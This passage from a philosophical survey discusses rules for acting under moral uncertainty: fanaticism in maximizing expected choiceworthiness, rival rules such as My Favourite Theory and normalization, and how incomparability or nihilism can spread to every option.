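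Baker adds an argument from margins of error. Suppose an amplification counts as fanatical when it multiplies the stakes by k or more. If someone rejects the version at exactly k because it is fanatical, she could easily have judged a version just below k fanatical too, and been wrong. Her belief is therefore too unreliable to be knowledge. This seems right at the borderline, but it leaves open that she knows a version at a trillion times k is false. Baker's case therefore has to rest mostly on the argument from equal evidence.

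In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) draws a different conclusion from the same fact. He argues that because arguments for utilitarianism don't support any particular amplitude, any way of dividing credence between its amplifications looks arbitrary, and so do the resulting recommendations of MEC.

Some divisions also make the sum infinite. Suppose someone gives half her credence in utilitarianism to the ordinary version, a quarter to one with doubled stakes, an eighth to one with quadrupled stakes, and so on. Each of the infinitely many versions then contributes the same amount to an option's expected choiceworthiness. She can avoid this if her credence falls faster than the stakes grow, and it seems reasonable to think it should. But MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord need to explain why, and the usual methods of ethics offer little help.

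### Uncertainty about fanaticism itself

Someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should presumably also be unsure how to handle it. Baker uses this against the bounded rule. In his first case, B beats A by 5 under MEC, while A beats B by about 5 under the bounded rule. If the fanatical theory's stakes are infinite, B's score under MEC becomes infinite too, but its score under the bounded rule stays at about 5. So if she weighs the two rules as MEC weighs moral theories, she should follow MEC even if she is nearly certain the bounded rule is correct. Baker doesn't claim she must do this, since there is no accepted theory of how to weigh decision rules. But he thinks defenders of the bounded rule should explain why she shouldn't.

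Some defenders of fanaticism turn this into a positive argument. Suppose you give equal credence to value being bounded and to fanaticism being true. Compare three prospects:

- 1,000 units of value if value is bounded, and nothing otherwise
- a billion units if fanaticism is true, and nothing otherwise
- a minuscule chance of infinite value if fanaticism is true, and nothing otherwise

The billion units seem better than the 1,000, because the odds are the same and the amount is far larger. The minuscule chance is better than the billion units if fanaticism is true, and no worse if it is false. By transitivity, the minuscule chance is also better than the 1,000 units. So a person who is merely unsure about fanaticism should act as if it were true.

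The argument doesn't simply assume its conclusion when the credences are equal, because many critics of fanaticism would accept a larger prize at the same odds. But it assumes that a unit of value means the same thing on both views, which someone who normalizes theories would deny. It also assumes that when a prospect has value only if fanaticism is true, your overall ranking must follow the fanatic's. A person with a bounded attitude to all choiceworthiness would reject this and rank the minuscule chance below the billion units, because she gives even infinite value limited weight.

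The case is weaker still if your credence in fanaticism is tiny. Preferring the finite prize then means accepting that you will almost certainly get nothing in exchange for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, which is what critics of fanaticism object to. So the argument then works only for people who already accept the kind of weighing it is supposed to support.

Baker leaves the defender of MEC one option, which is to deny that any further norm governs uncertainty about decision theory. On this view, a person should follow the true decision theory even if she doesn't know which one it is. The defender would also have to hold that the "ought" of moral uncertainty is a matter of rationality, that the same decision theory applies to moral and empirical uncertainty, and that this theory isn't fanatical.

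This would block the argument from uncertainty about fanaticism, but it is an awkward position for someone who believes in MEC. She thinks that a person unsure about morality deserves better advice than "do what is actually right", so it is hard to see why she should tell a person unsure about decision theory only to "follow the correct decision theory". Perhaps the regress of norms has to stop somewhere, but that doesn't explain why it should stop at uncertainty about decision theory.

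### Rules that avoid comparing stakes

If MEC is fanatical because it weighs stakes across theories, perhaps we should stop weighing them, for example by using variance normalization. With n equally weighted options, no option can score above √(n − 1) on a rescaled theory, so a theory with a credence of 0.00001 has very little influence unless there are billions of options. Baker objects that this goes too far. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a comic religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. Normalization gives the two views equal influence. But if she might have a grave duty to save lives, and otherwise has only a slight reason to go bowling, she should mostly save lives.

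This is a convincing objection to using normalization as a general solution to fanaticism. It is less of a problem for Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord, who normalize only when theories are incomparable. In those cases it isn't true that Singer's view has more at stake, so normalization doesn't disregard a real difference in stakes.

My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory you find most likely, isn't fanatical either, but it lets you take moral risks that you could avoid without sacrificing anything. Bykvist gives the example of a diner who is slightly more confident that eating factory-farmed meat is permissible than that it is wrong, and who knows that the vegetarian dish is permissible either way. Under this rule she may order the meat, even though ordering the vegetarian dish would remove the moral risk. The rule is also of little use to a utilitarian who divides her credence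 equally between several versions of utilitarianism.

Another alternative is a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates debate and bargain over what to do. A theory with a credence of 0.00001 would have one seat in 100,000, however high the stakes are according to that theory. Baker considers it an advantage of the parliament and My Favourite Theory that they avoid fanaticism without special modification.

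Gustafsson, who had previously defended My Favourite Theory, now thinks that rules of this sort have a serious flaw. Suppose you give equal credence to two theories, T₁ and T₂, and are about to hear a new argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6. You don't know which. You will then choose between a risky option and a safe one, with these values:

| | If T₁ is true | If T₂ is true |
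|---|---|---|
| Risky option, after an argument for T₁ | 5 | 1 |
| Risky option, after an argument for T₂ | 1 | 5 |
| Safe option, in either case | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, you take the risky option whichever argument you hear, because the theory you then favor ranks it higher. If T₁ is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will support T₁, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4. The calculation for T₂ is the same. You would therefore be following a plan that is worse on every theory you have any credence in, and you can know this without comparing the theories.

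The loss can be arbitrarily large. If we replace each 1 in the table with −1,000, the risky plan is worth −397 on both theories, but My Favourite Theory still requires it.

Gustafsson shows that the Borda rule and variance normalization have the same problem when they consider only the options available at the time of choice. With two options, both follow the more likely theory. Since the book uses these methods for ordinal and incomparable theories, the objection applies to part of its account. MEC avoids the problem if the person keeps the same exchange rate between theories throughout. With a one-to-one rate, she compares 3.4 with 4 after either argument and takes the safe option.

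One could try to avoid the problem by choosing a whole plan in advance and sticking to it, but that would mean ignoring the new moral argument or letting options that are no longer available affect what one should do now. A moral parliament probably faces the same dilemma, although Gustafsson doesn't discuss it. If the delegates vote on each choice as it comes up, the majority will choose the risky option each time. They could agree beforehand always to choose the safe option, which would benefit both sides, but the agreement would have to bind whichever side later gained the majority.

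Gustafsson concludes that MEC may still be our best approach, even if its exchange rates are arbitrary. That is a much weaker endorsement than MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord hoped for, but it undercuts Baker's suggestion that the rival rules have an advantage because they aren't fanatical.

The same trade-off matters for artificial agents. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, describe a firefighting robot with 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a deontological theory whose scores are thousands of times larger. Under MEC, the robot enters the room that the deontological theory favours. They prove that a theory with sufficiently high stakes can determine MEC's choice at any positive credence, and propose averaging the scores after trimming the extremes, or using the credence-weighted median. The median is never fanatical in their sense,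 but once one theory has more than half the credence, the others have no effect on the result.

### Weighing desires instead of choiceworthiness

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, keeps the weighted average but changes the numbers being averaged. For each theory, Makins would ask how much the person would want the option if she supposed the theory were true, given her own interests and anything else she cares about. Because these desires all belong to one person, they can be compared on a single scale even if the theories have no common scale.

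In Makins's example, a lottery winner has 40% credence in an impartial theory on which giving to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving to her family is worth 10. She has 60% credence in a theory that favors family, on which they are worth 40 and 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for her family. Suppose her desire to give to the charity would have a strength of only 30 even if she were convinced of the impartial theory, and her other desires match the original figures. The charity then scores 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 36, which is less than 40, so she should give to her family. If the strength were 70, the charity would score 52 and she should give to the charity.

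A theory with enormous stakes then dominates only if the person would care enormously about those stakes on the supposition that the theory was true. Makins thinks domination is unobjectionable in that case, because the choice reflects what she wants. Instrumental rationality doesn't require anyone to have such desires, since it is about pursuing one's ends effectively.

One objection rests on the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate people. Makins replies that moral judgments could always motivate people somewhat without motivating them as much as the theory's stakes would warrant. Fanaticism would return only on the stronger view that moral judgments override every other motive, and people who hold that view may not find fanaticism so troubling.

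A more basic limitation is that, for the morally conscientious person whom Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord have in mind, Makins's rule gives the same results as MEC, including the fanatical ones. It gives different results only for someone who, if she accepted a moral theory, would care less about its stakes than she thought she should. Makins allows that we may criticize such a person morally. Her choice may be a rational way to get what she wants, but she was asking what to do because she wanted to act well.

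## How one theory's incomparability can spread to every option

Fanatical theories distort MEC by putting enormous numbers into the sum, but MEC also fails when a theory assigns no number to an option. MacAskill (2013) raised this problem in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, using the example of nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad, right or wrong. If nihilism is true, no option is better than any other, and no two options are equally good either, so the choiceworthiness of every option is undefined. A weighted average with an undefined term is undefined, so MEC can't rank any options for someone with even a tiny credence in nihilism.

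Ross argued that we can ignore nihilism in practice. If another theory favors sending a runaway trolley left, and nihilism gives no reason to send it right, the reason to send it left is unopposed. This suggests a general principle that we should choose A over B if some theory we have credence in ranks A above B and none ranks B above A. In his doctoral thesis *Normative Uncertainty*, which has a chapter that closely follows the article, MacAskill (2014) objects that this principle can lead to circular choices, using the example of a world government choosing among three policies.

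| Policy | Population | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion people at well-being level 4, 1 billion at level 2 | Moderate damage |
| B | 2 billion at level 2 | Preserved |
| C | 5 billion at level 2, 5 billion at level 1 | Preserved |

The government divides its credence between three theories. On a person-affecting theory, where only populations of equal size are comparable, A is better than B because its average well-being is higher, and C is incomparable with both. On an environmentalist theory, where average well-being and nature both matter but can't be traded off against each other, B is better than C, and A is incomparable with both. On an egalitarian theory, where total well-being and equality both matter but can't be traded off, C is better than A, and B is incomparable with both. The principle therefore favors A over B, B over C, and C over A.

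MacAskill thinks the principle sounds right only because it is easy to confuse incomparability with equality. If every other theory ranked A and B as exactly equal, one theory's preference for A should settle the matter, but incomparable options aren't equal. Tarsney argues in *Rejecting Supererogationism* that such objections to dominance reasoning can largely be overcome.

Even if we could dismiss nihilism in this way, less extreme theories would cause the same problem. Suppose you have a little credence in a theory with two values that can never be traded off against each other. If there is any chance that option A would produce more of one value and less of the other than option B, the expected choiceworthiness of A relative to B is undefined. There is such a chance with almost any two options in real life.

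### Mild and radical incomparability

MacAskill and colleagues don't think all incomparability is this dangerous. They take an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could become either a clarinetist or a philosopher. On a view with mild incomparability, becoming an outstanding clarinetist is better than becoming a mediocre philosopher, but there may be no fact about how an excellent clarinetist's career compares with an excellent philosopher's. On a view with radical incomparability, two kinds of value can never be traded off, so if one option is better in one kind and worse in the other, the two options are unranked, no matter how large the gain or how small the loss.

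To handle mild incomparability, they propose the coherent completion account. A coherent completion of a theory fills the gaps in its ranking while keeping every comparison the theory makes. One option ranks above another overall if and only if it has higher expected choiceworthiness on every coherent completion of every theory the person has credence in. Two options are equal if their expected choiceworthiness is equal on all completions. Otherwise they are unranked.

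Suppose someone has 90% credence in a complete theory on which the clarinetist's career is better by 1 unit. She has 10% credence in a mildly incomplete theory whose completions range from the clarinetist's career being better by 3 units to the philosopher's being better by 3. At worst, the clarinetist's career is ahead by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so it ranks first. If the complete theory favored it by only 0.2, its overall advantage would range from −0.12 to 0.48, and the careers would be unranked. MacAskill and colleagues accept occasional gaps like this because one option will usually still rank first.

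The account fails for radical incomparability because nothing limits the range of completions. In the book's example, a decision-maker has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a view on which nobody's well-being can be compared with anyone else's. On that second view, one option is therefore better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. She can save a hundred lives, prevent a different person's headache, or do nothing.

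| | Utilitarianism (99.99%) | Radical incomparabilism (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| A: save a hundred lives | 1,000,000 | Better than C, incomparable with B |
| B: prevent one headache | 1 | Better than C, incomparable with A |
| C: do nothing | 0 | Worse than A and B |

One coherent completion of incomparabilism gives A a score of 1 and B a score of a trillion. A's expected choiceworthiness is then about 999,900, and B's is about 100 million. Other completions favor A, so the account leaves A and B unranked. It implies that she has no more reason to save the hundred lives than to prevent the headache, although both options still rank above doing nothing.

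Lowering her credence in incomparabilism doesn't help, because a completion can put B ahead by any amount. At a credence of 0.01%, a lead of 10 billion is enough to block the verdict, and at one in a trillion, a lead of about 10^18 is enough. This resembles fanaticism, except that the large numbers come entirely from how we fill the gaps in incomparabilism, which doesn't itself imply that a great deal is at stake.

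### Normalizing the completions

In reply, MacAskill and colleagues question the assumption that the completions share a unit with utilitarianism. They ask why we should assume that a theory with so much incomparability is comparable with other theories. They would treat its completions as incomparable with utilitarianism and apply variance normalization, as they do for other incomparable theories.

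They check the completion that disagrees most with utilitarianism. It gives B a score of 1, C a score of 0, and A a score just above 0. The mean is about 1/3, and the variance is about

((1/3)² + (2/3)² + (1/3)²) / 3 = 2/9.

Dividing the utilitarian scores by a million gives 1 for A, almost 0 for B, and 0 for C, so the mean and variance are again about 1/3 and 2/9. This makes A's lead on utilitarianism about as large as B's lead on the completion. Weighted by credence, A is ahead by 0.9999 − 0.0001 = 0.9998 in these units. Since A wins on the completion least favorable to it, it wins on every completion.

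This is a good answer to the example. A would win as long as utilitarianism had more than about half of her credence, which is far less than it has. But the example is unusually easy because, on utilitarianism, B is almost as bad as doing nothing.

Suppose instead that the utilitarian scores are 1 for A, 1 − d for B, and 0 for C, where d is small. The variance is still close to 2/9, but A's lead over B is now only d, while the completion least favorable to A still puts B ahead by about 1. A therefore wins on every completion only if d is greater than roughly her credence in incomparabilism divided by her credence in utilitarianism. If her credence in incomparabilism is 1%, that threshold is about 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101.

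Suppose she can save 1,000 people, save 995 different people, or do nothing. Then d is 0.005, so the two rescues are unranked even though she is 99% sure that saving the 1,000 is better. If she could instead save a million people or 995,000 others, d would be the same, and the account would not rank the rescues despite a difference of 5,000 lives.

If we remove the option of doing nothing, the other two options become comparable. Normalization then favors the option that ranks higher on the more likely theory, so she should save the 1,000. It is odd that having the option to save nobody, which she would never choose, should make it unclear which group to save.

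Adding options can also raise the threshold above one half. Suppose she must choose one of 100 acts, each affecting different people. Fifty would each save a hundred people, and the other 50 would each prevent one headache. On utilitarianism, the normalized gap between saving any group and preventing any headache is 2. But a completion of incomparabilism can put preventing one of the headaches at the top, saving one of the groups at the bottom, and the other 98 acts midway between them. The gap between top and bottom is then √200, or about 14, and she needs about 88% credence in utilitarianism before saving any group beats preventing any headache.

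Normalizing over every conceivable option would stop the verdict from changing with which options are available. But it could bring back the original problem. If A and B made up only a tiny share of the options, a completion could place them very far apart with little effect on the variance, unless the theory's few comparisons tied many other options to them. So the reply depends on normalizing over only the available options, which the book favors tentatively.

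### A value that both theories recognize

MacAskill and colleagues report an objection that Tarsney put to them. Hedonistic utilitarianism values only pleasure, while another theory might hold that pleasure and beauty both matter but are radically incomparable. Intuitively, pleasure should matter equally on both theories. If so, it can't be right to treat the two theories as wholly incomparable.

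Accepting this intuition would make the incomparability spread again. If the two theories share a unit of pleasure, but the second sets no exchange rate between pleasure and beauty, its completions can value beauty arbitrarily highly relative to pleasure. Even if we gave the second theory only 1% credence, some completion would value beauty highly enough to outweigh any given amount of pleasure.

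MacAskill and colleagues reply that they aren't wholly convinced it is a mistake to treat the theories as incomparable. As a fallback, they propose using variance normalization inside the incomparabilist theory to give pleasure and beauty equal variance across the options. The theories can then share a unit of pleasure without beauty having unlimited weight.

This blocks the infection, but it gives the theory an exchange rate between pleasure and beauty when, according to the theory, there is none. Suppose there are only two options, one with slightly more pleasure and one with vastly more beauty. The first scores 1 for pleasure and −1 for beauty, and the second scores −1 for pleasure and 1 for beauty, so they tie. Any credence in hedonism then decides in favor of the first option. This is defensible, since hedonism is the only theory here that ranks the options, but it means the amount of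 beauty at stake makes no difference.

It is also unclear how the reply fits with the universal scale. Any two amounts of choiceworthiness on one scale can be compared, so incomparable options can't both have amounts on it. This is a reason to think that radical incomparabilism doesn't belong on the scale at all. But Tarsney's example seems to belong there in part, since its pleasure looks just like the utilitarian's.

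A morally uncertain person should also be unsure whether the completions are comparable with utilitarianism. In the headache case, suppose she gives one hundredth of her 0.01% credence, or one in a million, to a version of incomparabilism whose completions share the utilitarian unit. Even at that credence, a completion that puts the headache ahead by 2 trillion units outweighs the hundred lives. Like the suggestion that absolutism is only a ranking, the reply works only for someone who can almost completely rule out the troublesome version.

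### Dealing with the gaps first

The solution in MacAskill's thesis is to change the order of the steps. On the completion account, we first combine the theories, gaps included, and then decide what to do about any gaps that remain. MacAskill would instead work out, for each theory separately, what it would be rational to do if that theory were true, and then combine the answers.

Terry, for example, has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in nihilism, and can either save a billion happy people or let them die. On the completion account, the options are unranked because some completion of nihilism makes letting them die better by the value of a trillion lives. On the revised procedure, saving them is rational if utilitarianism is true, and either choice is rationally permissible if nihilism is true. Terry should therefore save them, and under this procedure nihilism never affects what anyone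 should do.

This works better than the book's reply. In the choice between saving 1,000 people and saving 995 others, incomparabilism permits either rescue, so any positive credence in utilitarianism settles the choice in favor of the 1,000. This holds whether or not doing nothing is also an option.

However, this solution brings back the circle. If the world government chooses between its policies two at a time, it should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, because in each pair only one theory ranks one policy above the other. MacAskill used the same circle against Ross, but he accepts it here because the solution is meant for "permissivists", who already think such a pattern can be rational when values are incomparable. With equal credence in the three theories, the book's method avoids the circle but leaves all three pairs unranked, because the two theories that don't rank a given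 pair have completions that outweigh the third theory.

MacAskill sees no similar solution for people who reject the pattern. They might choose one completion of each theory and stick to it, but an arbitrary completion of nihilism could still require Terry to let a billion people die.

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, doubts that the problem has much to do with moral uncertainty in particular. An investor may think that patriotism and family are incomparable values, and have a vanishingly small credence that her investments involve a conflict between them. Nobody would conclude from this that she can't rationally maximize her expected returns. Tarsney compares the problem to Pascal's Wager and expects decision theory to provide a general solution to both.

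Of the two approaches Tarsney mentions, ignoring sufficiently small probabilities would work here. Buchak's risk-weighted theory looks less promising, because a completion can offset any reduction in a probability's weight that leaves it positive. Tarsney also concedes that a solution for tiny probabilities wouldn't help someone with substantial credence in incomparability. The book's method does better there, because it implies that someone with 20% credence in radical incomparabilism and 80% in utilitarianism should still save the hundred lives rather than prevent the headache.

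### Incomplete preferences under risk

The completion account belongs to a family of theories that represent incomplete preferences by a set of complete ones. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, raises a problem for this family. Imagine a shopper with no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges. She doesn't prefer gaining four apples and losing two oranges to keeping what she has, and she doesn't prefer gaining four oranges and losing two apples either. A fair coin toss between these trades has an expected gain of one apple and one orange. If an apple is worth w and an orange v, the toss is worth

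½(4w − 2v) + ½(4v − 2w) = w + v,

which is positive on every completion that values both fruits. So she should accept the toss, even though she is certain to end up with a trade she doesn't prefer to what she has now. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Lederman develops a theory that keeps this principle and gives up Independence, on which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes which is better.

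In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use Negative Dominance to argue against incomparability itself. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and a coin toss decides how two people will live. In the first lottery, one person becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin decides which. In the second, both get a slightly better version of the artist's life on heads, and both become bankers on tails. The second lottery gives each person better prospects, so it seems better overall. But none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first, so Negative Dominance implies that the second lottery isn't better.

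Tarsney and colleagues present this as a reason to deny that the lives are incomparable. They add that anyone who wants to keep incomparability should probably reject Negative Dominance, especially if they think of incomparability as indeterminacy between complete rankings. The argument wouldn't stop incomparability from spreading, since someone persuaded by it could still have some credence in incomparability.

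The completion account, as stated, doesn't require us to complete different theories in the same way. Suppose someone is equally confident in two theories on which beauty and knowledge are incomparable. On the first, option X produces beauty plus a small bonus and option Y produces knowledge. On the second, X produces knowledge plus the bonus and Y produces beauty. X therefore offers the same chance of each value as Y, and a bonus as well. If we complete the theories separately, we can rank knowledge far above beauty on the first and far below it on the second, so that Y is better on both. Other completions favour X, so X and Y are unranked. If we use the same completion for both theories, X always ranks above Y overall.

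Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the verdict that favors X in the corresponding cases of ordinary risk. They argue that we should prefer a gamble that gives us the same chances of better outcomes, even when we can't say that it will turn out better in any given case. Caspar Hare's prospectism, which MacAskill considers very similar to the completion account, also judges options by the probabilities of their possible outcomes. If this is also right for moral uncertainty, theories with the same values should share a completion and therefore a scale. This supports Tarsney's view that a theory with internal incomparability can still be comparable with other theories.

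### Unforeseeable effects

*Incomparability Implies Nihilism* argues from the assumption that incomparability is true, rather than from a small credence in it. Driving to the store delays other drivers, which changes when they conceive children and eventually replaces billions of future people with others. If many of these people's lives are incomparable, the futures with and without the drive are incomparable too, and neither a small benefit to the driver nor even saving a life would change that. Almost nothing we do would then make the world better or worse. Variance normalization doesn't address this argument, because the argument applies even to someone who is certain of a single moral theory.

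The natural reply is that driving and staying at home have the same chances of producing each of these remote effects. The effects then cancel out in expectation, and the benefit to the driver makes driving the better option. The completion account gives the same result, because the effects cancel out on every completion.

The essay objects that this makes our judgments unstable. Suppose you plan to drive at 2 pm, and you know that at 1:30 you will learn who the trip would replace with whom, such as Steve the artist with Mary the neuroscientist. You approve of the drive now, but you can predict that you won't once you learn the details, whatever they are. Wilkinson used the same kind of foreseeable reversal in the Indus Valley argument to defend fanaticism. Here it is a reason against judging options by their prospects, but if we didn't judge them that way, we would have no reason to drive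 to the store or to save a life.
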